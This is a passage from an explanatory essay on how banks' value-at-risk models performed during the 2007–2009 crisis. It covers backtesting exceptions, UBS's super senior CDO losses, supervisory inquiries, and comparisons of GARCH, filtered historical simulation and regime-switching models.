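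The tests for bunching also gave mixed results within the crisis. They showed clear bunching at banks 1, 4 and 5, only weak signs of it at bank 3, and none at bank 2. Bank 2's model passed because its exceptions occurred on one day in ten throughout, and these tests detect exceptions that cluster, not ones that are frequent but steady.

### Were the banks too cautious before the crisis?

For years, the banks' losses almost never exceeded VaR, so the banks appear to have set it much too high. Their average VaRs were about two to three and a half times the actual 1% loss. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute at least some of the gap to fees, commissions and interest, which the banks counted in their trading results but left out of VaR.

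Their figures suggest that this income could explain most of it. Before the crisis, the average daily result at banks 1 to 4 was between 0.8 and 1.2 standard deviations above zero. Suppose a bank's daily results follow a normal curve with an average one standard deviation above zero, but the bank sets VaR at 2.33 standard deviations as if the average were zero. A loss larger than VaR is then more than 3.33 standard deviations below the average, and happens on about one day in 2,300, or once in nine years, instead of one day in 100.

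The four banks' VaRs were within 20% of 2.33 times the standard deviation of their results. The VaRs therefore roughly matched how much the results varied, and steady income masked the losses. This calculation is rough because the results were not normally distributed and the income itself varied. But it means that a long record without exceptions does not show that a bank's model had a generous margin for error.

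The income gave much less protection during the crisis. The average daily result was less than half a standard deviation above zero at every bank, and it was negative at bank 2. The remaining income would still have hidden some exceptions, so the crisis rates in the table probably understate how often losses on the positions alone exceeded VaR.

### Why VaR took months to adjust

The banks recalculated VaR every day with their latest positions, but the market data they used changed much more slowly. They used long windows and waited between a day and a quarter to add new data, about a month on average, though some may have shortened this lag during the crisis. If volatility triples, a bank with a one-month lag should expect four or five exceptions before the first day of the crisis enters its window. Even then, the estimate rises slowly because the crisis days fill only a small part of a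 long window.

O'Brien and Szerszen measured this slowness by splitting the variation in each series into fast and slow movements. During the crisis, between 80% and 98% of the variation in the size of the banks' daily results came from fluctuations with a cycle shorter than 63 trading days (about three months). The share was only 10% to 22% for the banks' VaRs. Daily results began to swing widely early in the crisis and continued to do so, while the average VaR rose slowly until late 2008.

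The choice of method does not explain which banks did worst. Three of the five used standard historical simulation, two of them among the better performers (banks 1, 3 and 5) and one of the two worse ones (banks 2 and 4). At the better performers, VaR was too low but still had some value for ranking days, since a higher VaR went with larger gains or losses the next day. At banks 2 and 4, VaR had no significant relation to the size of the next day's result.

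Banks' VaRs had shown the same pattern before 2007. A study by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien of six large American banks from 1998 to 2000 found that VaRs were generally too high, with a cluster of exceptions after Russia's default in August 1998. O'Brien and Szerszeń's *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), an extended version of the five-bank study, found that the banks' VaRs were too high again after the crisis.

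### What the GARCH benchmarks did better and worse

To test whether a faster-adapting model would have helped, O'Brien and Szerszen built several alternatives using only each bank's past trading results. For each day, they refitted every model to the previous two years of results and forecast the next day's 99% VaR. Leaving out the bank's current positions should have put these models at a disadvantage.

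One alternative was a GARCH model with a normal curve around its volatility forecast. Before the crisis its exception rate averaged 0.9%, almost exactly right, partly because the fees and other income were already in the results it used. In the crisis it compared with the banks' own models and with a plain historical simulation of past results as follows:

| Bank | Bank's own VaR | Historical simulation of past results | GARCH with normal curve |
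|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 10.0% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 5.1% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 5.1% | 3.1% |

The GARCH model had a big advantage only at banks 2 and 4, whose own VaRs had hardly reacted. At the other three banks its exception rate was little or no better than the bank's own, and at bank 5 it was slightly worse. The model's exceptions were more spread out, with significant bunching only at bank 4, but they were still two to three times as frequent as they should have been.

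The model also overreacted to very large one-day losses. It raised its volatility forecast sharply and kept it high for some time, but the following days were often much quieter than it predicted. At banks 2 and 4, which had the most extreme losses, its forecasts were not useful for predicting the size of the next day's result. At banks 3 and 5, the banks' own VaRs distinguished volatile days from quiet ones better than the model did. A model can thus have about the right number of exceptions partly because its VaR is too high after each shock.

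Replacing the normal curve with a fatter-tailed t distribution helped a little at banks 1, 3 and 5 but made results worse at banks 2 and 4. Bank 2's exception rate was 7.1% with the t distribution, against 3.4% with the normal curve. A GARCH model with a t distribution can respond to a huge loss by raising its volatility estimate, as a shift to a more volatile regime would require, or by treating the loss as a rare draw from the tail and leaving the estimate almost unchanged. At banks 2 and 4 it did more of the latter, so its VaR stayed low while large losses continued.

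O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a model that allowed for sudden jumps. It reacted slowly and had frequent, large exceptions, because estimating how often jumps occur required a long history and because the model assumed that one jump did not make another more likely.

A bank could not simply have replaced its VaR with the GARCH benchmark, because the benchmark gives one figure for the whole trading business and a manager could not use it to decide which positions to cut. O'Brien and Szerszen suggest that a bank run a historical simulation on its current positions and then fit a volatility forecast to the results. They did not test this method because they had no data on positions.

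### The counts that banks disclosed

Banks' public reports show how many exceptions each named bank had, but these counts are comparable only if the banks use the same confidence level. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article in the trade magazine *Risk*, notes that European banks report VaR at 99% and most American banks at 95%. Over a quarter of about 63 trading days, an accurate 99% model should produce 0.6 exceptions on average and an accurate 95% model about three.

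The figures for the third quarter of 2007 come from *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, also in *Risk*, and those for 2008 come from Finger. The last column gives the chance that an accurate model would produce at least that many exceptions, assuming that days are independent.

| Bank and period | Confidence level | Exceptions | Expected | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, Q3 2007 | 99% | 16 | 0.6 | practically zero |
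| Credit Suisse, Q3 2007 | 99% | 7 | 0.6 | 1 in 300,000 |
| Bear Stearns, Q3 2007 | 95% | 10 | 3.2 | 1 in 900 |
| Goldman Sachs, Q3 2007 | 95% | 5 | 3.2 | 21% |
| Lehman Brothers, Q3 2007 | 95% | 3 | 3.2 | 62% |
| UBS, 2008 | 99% | 50 | 2.5 | practically zero |
| Bank of America, 2008 | 99% | 2 | 2.5 | 71% |

Bear Stearns had more exceptions than Credit Suisse, but Credit Suisse's seven are much stronger evidence of a faulty model. Goldman Sachs had five, which is unremarkable for a 95% VaR, in the same quarter that its CFO, David Viniar, described 25-standard-deviation moves. Both can be true if the extreme moves hit particular funds and not the bank's trading as a whole.

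Lehman had three exceptions, about as many as a sound model would give, yet it went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule* concludes more generally that exceptions did not predict which banks would get into trouble. A daily count covers only losses that a bank records on its trading book that day. It leaves out ordinary loans and the risk that the bank's lenders are about to withdraw.

UBS's 16 exceptions were its first since 1998. A correct 99% model would have produced about 20 in the years between, so their absence was a sign that VaR and the reported results did not match. If UBS's income protected it as much as the American banks' income protected them, an ordinary model would have produced roughly one exception or none. UBS's exceptions continued through 2008 at nearly one a week.

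The banks offered different explanations in 2007. Some blamed unusual volatility, while Credit Suisse planned to build higher correlations into its models. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses". Reported VaRs eventually rose. In *The risk of value-at-risk*, a survey of large banks' figures for 2008, Alexander Campbell found massive increases in almost every category, with the sharpest in the last quarter. That matches the slow rise in the five American banks' confidential records.

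### The dispute over window length

If VaR failed because the data were too calm, a longer window seems the natural remedy. *The Turner Review* (2009), published by Britain's bank regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), took this view. It blamed short windows, such as 12 months, and the assumption that returns follow a normal curve.

Its main concern was procyclicality, the tendency of a rule to require little capital in good times and more in bad times. A quiet year lowers VaR and therefore the capital a bank needs for a given position. Banks and other investors then take larger positions, which makes markets more liquid and quieter still. When confidence breaks, the process reverses, and banks have little capital to absorb the losses. At four large banks in 2007, the capital requirement for market risk was between 0.1% and 1.1% of trading assets, although those assets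 made up between 27% and 57% of the banks' total assets.

Finger replied that long data windows had caused the underestimates, not short ones as the FSA thought. UBS gave equal weight to five years of data, as the proposed remedy would require, and had 50 exceptions in 2008. The bank warned that its model "does not respond quickly to periods of heightened volatility". Bank of America had started updating its data more often so that VaR would react faster, and had two exceptions.

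The two banks held different portfolios, so UBS may have had more exceptions because its positions were worse. O'Brien and Szerszen made a fairer comparison by running historical simulation on the same five banks' results with one-year and two-year windows. In the crisis, the average exception rate was 4.5% with two years of data and 3.5% with one. Before the crisis, both windows averaged 1.4%, but the one-year rate was slightly closer to 1% at three of the four banks. This modestly supports Finger, but in the crisis the shorter window still produced three and a half times as many exceptions as it should have, and they still came in clusters.

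The disagreement is partly about what VaR is for. A trader's risk manager wants a forecast for tomorrow, which should rise and fall with the market, while a regulator wants a capital buffer, which a bank must build before a crisis. In the invented market used earlier, daily volatility is 1% in calm periods and 3% in a crisis. Suppose one bank in this market uses a one-year window and another uses a five-year window that happens to include half a year of turbulence from almost five years before.

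| | 99% VaR on the eve of the crisis | 99% VaR after a year of crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One-year window | 2.3% | 7.0% |
| Five-year window | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| Correct forecast for the next day | 2.3% | 7.0% |

The one-year window gives the correct forecast on both dates, although it would have lagged badly in between. The five-year window is wrong both times but provides a better buffer, since a bank that bases its capital on it would enter the crisis with about two thirds more than one using the one-year window. On the eve of the crisis, neither window gives a figure close to the 7.0% that the bank will soon need. The five-year window's advantage also depends on its data happening to include an earlier period of turbulence.

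The FSA thought that even a ten-year window of data would probably have failed to reveal the scale of the risks, and it questioned whether past price movements can support firm probabilities about future ones at all. It therefore wanted stress tests alongside VaR and a fundamental review of how regulators used VaR to set capital requirements.

Finger also wanted to stop setting capital as a multiple of VaR, but for a different reason. He thought a good short-term forecast should be procyclical, and that regulators who tried to smooth it would get a bad forecast and a bad capital rule. He also thought ten days was too short a horizon for capital, because dangerous positions build up over quarters or years. The two sides disagreed about whether VaR had failed as a forecast, but both doubted that one number could serve as a short-term forecast and as the basis for capital.

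Changing the length of the window does not help if the model leaves out a risk. Finger considered such omissions the most neglected cause of bad VaR figures. A bank might, for example, assume that the gap between two similar prices never changes, or use the yields of ordinary corporate bonds to represent a mortgage security with the same credit rating. Finger proposed a separate backtest that would compare an instrument's actual price changes with those its risk model implied. If the instrument had no market prices, regulators could refuse to let the bank use a model for it. UBS's exceptions may owe as much to omitted risks as to its five-year window, since the bank did not know the extent of its exposure to risky American mortgages until August 2007, according to the Swiss banking supervisor (SFBC, 2008).

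## What inquiries into the largest losses found

A count of exceptions alone can't show whether a bank underestimated volatility or left a risk out of its model. The inquiries into the largest losses are more useful for this, because investigators could question the people responsible and see what their managers had been told. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) covers UBS, which lost far more than most of its competitors. The Commission first required UBS to investigate itself, using a detailed questionnaire, and then made its own inquiries. Its findings agreed with the bank's on every important point. UBS published a summary of its own findings for shareholders in April 2008.

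### How UBS came to hold $50 billion of super senior tranches

Subprime mortgages are home loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Banks pooled these loans into securities and cut the securities into slices that bore losses in a fixed order. They then pooled many of the riskier slices into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which they sliced again. The super senior tranche is the last slice of a CDO to bear losses, and the rating agencies gave it their top rating, AAA.

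Between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, UBS wrote down its holdings by about $42.8 billion. Super senior tranches accounted for about $21.7 billion of this. The rest came from other AAA securities, bought by the unit that managed the bank's spare cash, and from Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house investment business. Just before the crisis, UBS held super senior tranches with a face value of about $50 billion, so it wrote down around 43% of holdings it had considered almost free of risk.

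UBS created many of these tranches itself. Its CDO desk earned fees by assembling and selling CDOs, but it kept the super senior part because outside investors did not want something that paid so little interest. With its high credit rating, UBS could borrow cheaply, and it lent to all its businesses on the same terms whatever they bought. The desk used this money to hold the tranches, hedged the small risk it thought remained, and booked the margin as profit at once. The margin was so thin that the trade was worth doing only on a very large scale.

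According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, UBS's directors kept a conservative attitude to risk until August 2007, and the bank repeatedly refused requests for higher risk limits. Its preference for securities over loans led it towards the assets that became unsaleable in 2007. UBS had preferred securities since losing heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, because it expected to be able to sell them, whereas it could not sell loans.

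Strict VaR limits may even have made the losses worse, because they restrict only positions that add to VaR. A desk under pressure to grow therefore has a reason to buy whatever the model rates as riskless. The bank then accumulates the positions whose risk the model understates most, so the model's errors do not average out across the portfolio.

### How the risk dropped out of the reports

Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, notes that UBS mapped its AAA tranches to the yields of ordinary AAA corporate bonds. The bank thus measured the risk of repackaged subprime mortgage securities as if they were the debt of very sound companies. UBS regarded the positions as neutral for VaR, so it left them out of important internal risk reports. A limit on their face value would have caught them anyway, but most of the business lines had none. CNNMoney's *How UBS came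 undone* (2008) quotes the shareholder report as admitting that there were "no aggregate notional limits" on the CDOs the bank was assembling in 2006 and 2007.

Senior managers also received only net figures, so positions that the bank considered hedged did not appear in their reports at all. Some of these hedges covered losses only up to 2–4% of the position's value. If a $1 billion position fell by 43%, such a hedge would pay $20–40 million and leave the bank with a loss of roughly $400 million, but the reports would have shown no exposure.

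UBS also bought protection on individual tranches from specialist bond insurers, and judged those insurers mainly by its own internal ratings. Falling CDO prices would weaken the insurers too, making the protection least reliable when the bank needed it, and UBS did not allow for this.

Stress tests were the main risk tool of UBS's top executives, but the bank based its stress scenarios on historical statistics, and its staff had discarded harsher settings as unrealistic. *Risk* magazine's article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, citing the shareholder report, says that UBS had not analysed the risks specific to housing, and that both VaR and the stress tests used data from five years of "relatively positive growth". Because they shared this history, the stress tests were not an independent check on VaR.

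The unit that managed spare cash made a related mistake by assuming it could sell its AAA securities within a month at an acceptable price. It couldn't, and UBS wrote down its liquidity reserve, which was meant for emergencies, by $1.99 billion.

### A calm history borrowed from other bonds

In the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008), bank supervisors from five countries reported that several firms with large losses had, like UBS, used the low historical volatility of top-rated corporate debt as a stand-in for that of super senior tranches. To see why this goes wrong, suppose, as a simplification, that each mortgage pool has a slice that bears the pool's losses between 8% and 10%. A CDO collects these slices from many pools, and its super senior tranche bears whatever the CDO loses beyond the first 40%.

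| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the slices in the CDO | Loss on the super senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 8.8% | 40% | 0% |
| 9.4% | 70% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% |

The tranche loses nothing until mortgage losses reach 8.8%, and it is worthless at 10%. Prices from years when mortgage pools lost 2% don't show this risk. Jorion compares holding such a tranche to selling insurance against a large fall in house prices, which appears to provide steady income until prices fall sharply.

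The example also assumes that all pools do equally badly. If a third of them lost 10% and the others stayed below 8%, the slices together would lose a third of their value, but the super senior tranche would lose nothing. The AAA rating therefore depended on mortgage pools in different places not failing together. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official American inquiry, found that the CDO models had relied on good loans in one region to offset losses in another. But borrowers defaulted in large numbers across the country.

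Corporate bonds do not have this cliff, because a highly rated bond loses value mostly when its own issuer gets into trouble. A CDO is built so that single defaults hardly affect it but a general downturn affects it heavily. A bank could feed thirty years of corporate bond prices into its model, recessions included, and learn almost nothing about how a nationwide fall in house prices would affect a super senior tranche. A longer calibration window helps only if the data come from the asset being modelled or from one that behaves like it.

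The tranches' own price history was also a poor guide to their risk, because they were new, rarely traded, and had existed only while house prices were rising. Some banks kept valuing them at or near face value even after the underlying mortgages had begun to deteriorate. A price that nobody updates has a measured volatility of zero, so these valuations made VaR too low. When the banks revalued the tranches, they recorded the whole loss at once.

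Under invented but plausible assumptions, a model calibrated to corporate bonds would have missed most of UBS's loss even if its data had come entirely from a crisis. Suppose that the extra yield on AAA corporate bonds over government bonds typically moves by 0.01 percentage points a day, and that a one-point rise lowers a tranche's price by 5%. A $50 billion holding then has a daily standard deviation of $25 million and a one-day 99% VaR of $58 million, or about $0.9 billion when scaled to a year by the square root of time. Tripling the volatility to represent a crisis in corporate bonds raises the annual VaR to $2.8 billion, about an eighth of the $21.7 billion that UBS wrote off.

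### What separated the banks that lost less

For its 2008 report, the Senior Supervisors Group sent a questionnaire to eleven large banks and securities firms whose results in 2007 ranged from good to very bad, and met their senior managers that November. Most of the differences it found between the firms concerned valuation and communication rather than statistics.

The firms that did better distrusted the rating agencies and employed their own analysts to value complex securities. Once the market became unsettled, some made traders sell part of a holding to find out what it would fetch. They also watched for disputes with other firms over the value of collateral, a sign that somebody's prices were wrong. Some managers asked their consumer-lending colleagues about default rates and cut back their CDO business in response. A few firms had spotted the danger by mid-2006, which gave them up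 to a year to sell or hedge while it was still cheap.

The firms with smaller losses used several measures of risk with different assumptions, including total face value, which requires no assumptions about correlation or volatility. The firms with larger losses tended to rely on one main system and accept its results. Several firms reported zero risk for a bond paired with insurance on it, because the two prices had moved together in the past. According to Jorion, such trades led to large losses in 2008 because most risk systems mapped the bond and its insurance to the same market factor.

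Firms also told the Senior Supervisors Group that VaR was between 10% and at least 200% higher when calculated with new market data than with data from the earlier, quieter period. For most firms the increase was 30–80%. If the higher figures were correct and returns were normally distributed, losses at most firms would have exceeded the old 99% VaR on about 4–10% of days, or two to six times a quarter.

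The firms reported between two and sixteen exceptions in the third quarter of 2007. Stale volatility can explain the lower part of that range. Sixteen exceptions, which matches UBS's count, would require a VaR about three and a half times too low, or losses from something other than ordinary market moves, such as late revaluations. This comparison is rough because some firms used a 95% VaR and the "new" data probably still included calm days.

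VaR was sometimes useful as a warning. Jorion retells a *New York Times* account of Goldman Sachs in December 2006, when losses on its mortgage desk exceeded VaR for several days in a row. Managers treated the model's error as information about the market, and the bank investigated and cut its exposure. One firm told the Senior Supervisors Group that it preferred a 95% VaR with a fast-moving volatility estimate for this purpose, because losses exceeded it often enough to prompt questions.

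A different weakness, funding, became decisive in 2008. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) deals mainly with it, because investors had come to doubt banks' balance sheets and then their ability to repay. The banks' plans for a loss of funding, a risk outside VaR, had failed in much the same way as their stress tests. In 2007, many banks had assumed that the worst case would be trouble at their own firm and that they could always borrow against good collateral.

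### Merrill Lynch's $30.4 billion

In 2006, as house prices peaked, the insurer AIG began to withdraw from insuring subprime CDOs. The FCIC found that securities firms then started to keep much of the risk of their own deals, and continued making them into 2007 without an outside party to take the final losses. As buyers disappeared, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, like UBS, had to keep ever larger amounts of the super senior tranches they had created.

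Merrill Lynch's mortgage-related holdings reached $30.4 billion. The amount "startled" the chief executive, Stanley O'Neal, according to HousingWire, a housing-finance publication that reported on the inquiry's evidence. Other documents and interviews indicated that top officials already knew of the firm's heavy exposure to CDOs and did not disclose it.

Merrill had admitted that its VaR underestimated its losses, but even without a better VaR, adding up what the firm owned would have been enough to prompt questions about this position. Before AIG withdrew, the same business had passed much of this risk to others, so its growing inventory was a sign of change, whatever one thought about mortgages.

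### Was VaR central?

In 2009, Bookstaber told Congress that although VaR cannot measure the risk of a crisis, it was not the main cause of the multi-billion-dollar write-downs. Banks could see without a model, he argued, that their inventories had grown from a few billion dollars to thirty or forty billion, and they knew that the securities were hard to sell and hard to value. Since their business was to package these securities and sell them on, they should have realized from the unsold inventory that the prices were wrong. He blamed managers who missed the build-up, or risk managers who lacked the courage or the support to stop it.

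His other reason was that many of the positions were never included in VaR, because they were off the balance sheet, too complex to model, or too new for the bank's systems. Supervisors let a bank use VaR to set capital only for assets its model could handle. For many complex mortgage securities, banks had to use a simpler charge based on credit ratings, and that charge also turned out to be far too low.

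That second argument removes some of the blame from VaR, but not from the practice of borrowing a risk estimate from something else. A super senior tranche's low measured risk came from its AAA rating, whether a bank included the tranche in VaR using the prices of AAA corporate bonds or bypassed VaR and used a ratings table. UBS included its positions in VaR, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that they needed little capital as a result.

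The first argument fits Merrill Lynch better than UBS. The Commission concluded that net reporting had made it practically impossible for UBS's senior risk managers to recognise the full exposure. By August 2007 the bank had positions worth 173.8 billion Swiss francs that would gain if the American mortgage market rose and 66.1 billion that would gain if it fell, but senior management had received no concise overview of its subprime holdings. The traders could see the positions they held, but what people higher up could see depended on the risk measures, so it is hard to separate a failure of governance from a failure of models as cleanly as Bookstaber does.

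Even so, UBS's managers had several chances to act without a better model. They had been discussing a hard limit on the balance sheet since 2005, and a senior risk committee rejected one as late as March 2007. The bank's auditors told the same committee how suddenly losses could wipe out a CDO's lower tranches. The committee asked for an in-depth review of the investment bank's positions, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun. According to CNNMoney, the CDO desk bought billions of dollars more in mortgage CDOs in the second quarter of 2007 despite its own analysis of the market.

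Pay may have contributed to UBS's losses. AFP's *UBS explains huge subprime losses* (2008) lists the bank's pay structure among the causes UBS gave, along with risk controllers who did not sufficiently "challenge" the CDO desk. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that anyone had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus. Both can be true, because a bonus for short-term profit rewards even a trader who believes the position is safe.

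### Three failures in one loss

The inquiries describe three failures that call for different remedies. In one, which affected nearly every bank, volatility rose above the model's estimate. Newer data would have reduced this error. Most firms in the Senior Supervisors Group's survey needed a VaR 30–80% higher, a serious error but far too small to explain a 43% loss on a supposedly riskless asset.

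The model also left positions out or gave them a risk close to zero. This was probably the largest modelling error for the super senior tranches at UBS. Faster updating does not fix it, because tripling a risk estimate that is close to zero still leaves it close to zero. A bank has to check each position's mapping and compare the resulting risk estimate with a measure that does not depend on the mapping, such as face value.

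Managers also failed to act on what they could have known. At UBS and Merrill Lynch this was partly because of the missing positions, but other firms facing the same market and ratings did cut their exposure. No inquiry has divided the losses between these causes. UBS did not try to weigh the factors it listed, and the Swiss Federal Banking Commission concluded that the write-downs resulted from a combination of them rather than any single one.

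Hindsight makes the management failure look clearer than it was. The investigators knew which positions had lost money and worked backwards to the decisions behind them. They did not count the times a bank ignored similar warnings and nothing happened, or cut a position and missed a profit. René Stulz, quoted by Jorion, pointed out that a large loss is not in itself evidence of bad risk management, because a well-run bank can knowingly take a risk and be unlucky. This does not excuse UBS, which did not know what risk it was taking, but it does apply to comparisons between banks. The Senior Supervisors Group studied only eleven firms, so it could not separate the effect of good practices from the effect of starting with a smaller CDO business. It also judged the firms on results up to the end of 2007, before the worst of the crisis.

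The inquiries are only partly independent of one another. The Swiss regulator belonged to the Senior Supervisors Group, and its investigation of UBS built on the bank's own account. Supervisors also had reason to describe the crisis as hard to predict, since they had missed it too.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission wrote that nobody could have foreseen the practical consequences of the subprime crisis or its speed. UBS's own analysts had published much bad news about subprime mortgages in 2007, but they had not expected AAA securities to suffer. Jorion, however, cites a 2008 paper by Gunter Löffler, which found that standard statistical models of American house prices would have produced a forecast range wide enough to include the actual fall. If Löffler is right, UBS could have found a usable warning in the history of house prices, although the bond prices it put into its model contained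 none.

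## How regime-switching and other models performed in tests

No forecasting model can measure positions that a bank leaves out of it, but a better model might reduce another error the inquiries found, in which VaR stays too low after volatility has risen. Regime-switching models are designed for this problem. They assume that the market moves between calm and turbulent periods, and they estimate each day which kind of period it is in.

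The economist James Hamilton introduced regime switching to economics in 1989, when he described American output as switching between expansion and contraction. A regime-switching model of market returns has a small number of hidden states, or regimes, each with its own distribution of returns. Its transition probabilities are the chances of the market moving from one state to another from one day to the next. A computer finds the distributions and transition probabilities that make the past returns most likely, and the Hamilton filter then calculates how probable each state is today.

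### The filter

Chaudhary (2026), in *Multi-Scale Markov-Switching GARCH*, sets out the filter as two alternating steps, an update and a prediction. Suppose the model has a calm state and a crisis state, and let p be the probability, before the market opens, that today is a crisis day. After a return of r, Bayes' rule updates this probability:

p′ = p × f₁(r) / (p × f₁(r) + (1 − p) × f₀(r))

Here f₁(r) and f₀(r) are the probability densities of such a return in a crisis and in a calm period. The prediction step then allows for a change of regime overnight. If a is the daily chance of entering a crisis and b the daily chance of leaving one, the crisis probability for the next day is

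p(next) = p′ × (1 − b) + (1 − p′) × a

The forecast for the next day is a mixture of the two distributions, weighted by these probabilities, and VaR is a quantile of the mixture. With p now standing for the new probability, the 99% VaR solves

(1 − p) × F₀(−VaR) + p × F₁(−VaR) = 0.01

where F₀(−VaR) and F₁(−VaR) are the chances of a return below −VaR in each state. Pooling calm and crisis data leads to the same equation, but there the weight on the crisis is a fixed share of past days. Here it changes every day.

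### What the model does after a 4% loss

This example uses the same standard deviations as the earlier invented market, 1% in calm periods and 3% in a crisis, but its crises are shorter and more frequent. The daily chance of entering a crisis is 1% and of leaving one is 5%, so calm periods last 100 trading days on average and crises last 20. After a quiet spell, the crisis probability is 2% and the 99% VaR is 2.5%.

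The market then falls 4%. The prior odds were 49 to 1 against a crisis, but a fall of that size is about 400 times as likely in the crisis state as in the calm one, so the crisis probability rises to 89%. Because the regime may change overnight, the crisis probability for the next day is 85%, and the VaR is 6.8%. With a crisis probability of 100%, the VaR would be 7.0%.

| Loss today | Crisis probability after the update | 99% VaR for the next day |
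|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 4% | 2.9% |
| 3% | 27% | 5.3% |
| 4% | 89% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 99.8% | 6.9% |

The model adapts overnight, but the first loss was well above the VaR of 2.5%. The model also adapts this fast only after a large shock. Even in the crisis state, only 18% of days have a move of 4% or more in either direction, so if a crisis starts with smaller moves, VaR can stay too low for several days.

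The result also depends heavily on the transition probabilities. In the earlier version of this market, a crisis began on only 1 calm day in 2,500. At that rate, the crisis probability after a quiet spell would be below 0.1%, and the same 4% loss would raise it to less than 30%. A bank whose data contain one crisis has only that event from which to estimate how often crises start, and the estimate determines how quickly its model will detect the next one.

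### Joining switching to GARCH

The simple version holds volatility constant within each regime, although volatility also rises and falls within calm periods and within crises. Ardia, Bluteau and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting risk with Markov-switching GARCH models*, describe how researchers added this movement to the model. In 1994 Hamilton and Raul Susmel let volatility in each regime respond to recent shocks, but they left yesterday's variance out of the formula. Including it, as GARCH does, is difficult because yesterday's variance depends on which regime the market was in on every earlier day. Stephen Gray showed in 1996 that an exact calculation would have to cover every possible sequence of regimes, and two regimes over 1,500 days give more than 10⁴⁵¹ sequences. He therefore used an approximation, averaging the variances across regimes at each step. In 2004 Markus Haas, Stefan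 Mittnik and Marc Paolella avoided the problem by running a separate GARCH equation for each regime. Every equation receives the same daily return, and the filter sets how much weight each one gets. The drawback, as Chaudhary notes, is that a regime does not inherit the volatility of the regime before it.

### Two rivals without hidden states

Filtered historical simulation works like ordinary historical simulation, except that it adjusts each past market move for volatility before replaying it. A bank divides every past return by the volatility that a GARCH model forecast for that day, then multiplies the result by the volatility forecast for tomorrow. Suppose the market fell 2% on a day when the forecast was 0.8%. The fall was 2.5 times the forecast, so if tomorrow's forecast is 1.5%, the bank replays it as a fall of 3.75%.

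Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey proposed a different last step in 2000. They fitted the tail of the scaled losses with extreme value theory. If N of n scaled losses are larger than a threshold u, the 99% VaR is

VaR = σ × (u + (β/ξ) × ((0.01 × n/N)^(−ξ) − 1))

where σ is tomorrow's volatility forecast, and β and ξ are the scale and shape of the tail. With invented but plausible values (n = 1,000, N = 100, u = 1.3, β = 0.55 and ξ = 0.1), VaR is 2.7 times the volatility forecast. For a 99.9% VaR, the multiple is 4.5. A normal curve would give 2.3 and 3.1. At 99%, filtered historical simulation should give much the same answer, because it has ten observations beyond the quantile. At 99.9% it has only one, and the fitted tail becomes more useful.

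Both methods rely on the volatility forecast to detect a crisis, and a GARCH forecast changes more gradually than the switching model's probabilities. The table compares the forecast with those probabilities after the same 4% loss, using the GARCH coefficients from the first section. The last column assumes the loss was isolated and was followed by five quiet days, each with a move of 0.7%.

| Model | 99% VaR before the loss | Next day | After five quiet days |
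|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state switching | 2.5% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| GARCH with normal curve | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| GARCH with extreme value theory | 2.7% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

If a crisis has begun, the correct figure for the next day is 7.0%, and only the switching model comes close. The normal GARCH model would take about two weeks of crisis to reach 5.5%. If the loss was a one-off, the correct figure is still 2.3%, and the switching model's estimate is far too high, though not for long. The comparison favours the switching model in one respect, because I gave it the true volatility of the crisis in advance.

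 A real bank has to estimate that volatility from past crises.

### The largest comparison

Ardia and colleagues tested switching GARCH models against single-regime ones on 426 American stocks, 11 share indices and 8 exchange rates. They estimated each model on 1,500 days of returns, forecast the next day's VaR, and moved the window forward through 2,000 days, re-estimating the parameters every ten days. The tests ran from late 2008 to November 2016. Lehman Brothers had already failed when they began, so every model's estimation data already included the first year of the crisis. The study therefore shows how well the models forecast VaR once a crisis was under way, and how well their forecasts adjusted when it ended.

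Kupiec's test, which only counts exceptions, barely distinguished between the better models. Those with a skewed, fat-tailed distribution passed for nearly every asset, whether they had one regime or two. A stricter test, which also checks whether exceptions are predictable, distinguished between them more clearly. The table gives the share or number of assets for which the stricter test rejected the 99% VaR. In "asymmetric" models, a fall in price raises volatility more than an equally large rise does.

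| GARCH version | Stocks: one regime / two | Indices (of 11): one / two | Currencies (of 8): one / two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, normal curve | 54% / 14% | 10 / 7 | 3 / 2 |
| Symmetric, skewed fat tails | 24% / 18% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 1 |
| Asymmetric, normal curve | 32% / 6% | 10 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Asymmetric, skewed fat tails | 10% / 5% | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

A second regime helped the simplest model most, cutting its rejection rate for stocks from 54% to 14%. Adding asymmetry and fat tails instead, with a single regime, cut the rate to 10%. In models with both features, a second regime helped somewhat for stocks but made no difference for indices or currencies.

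On some measures, including accuracy at the 95% level, the switching model outperformed the single-regime model only after the turbulent years of 2008–2012. Ardia and colleagues suggest that the single-regime model's window of about six years still contained the crisis, which distorted its forecasts long after markets had calmed down. The switching model could return to its calm state, which helps a bank avoid holding too much capital but does not warn it of a crisis.

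The gains also did not carry over fully to the ten-day horizon used in the capital rules. For stocks, the two kinds of model did not differ significantly on most measures. For exchange rates, single-regime models were better on one measure of the 99% VaR. Juri Marcucci's early comparison, *Forecasting Stock Market Volatility with Regime-Switching GARCH Models*, similarly found that switching models forecast the volatility of American shares best over short horizons, but that asymmetric single-regime models tended to be better beyond one week.

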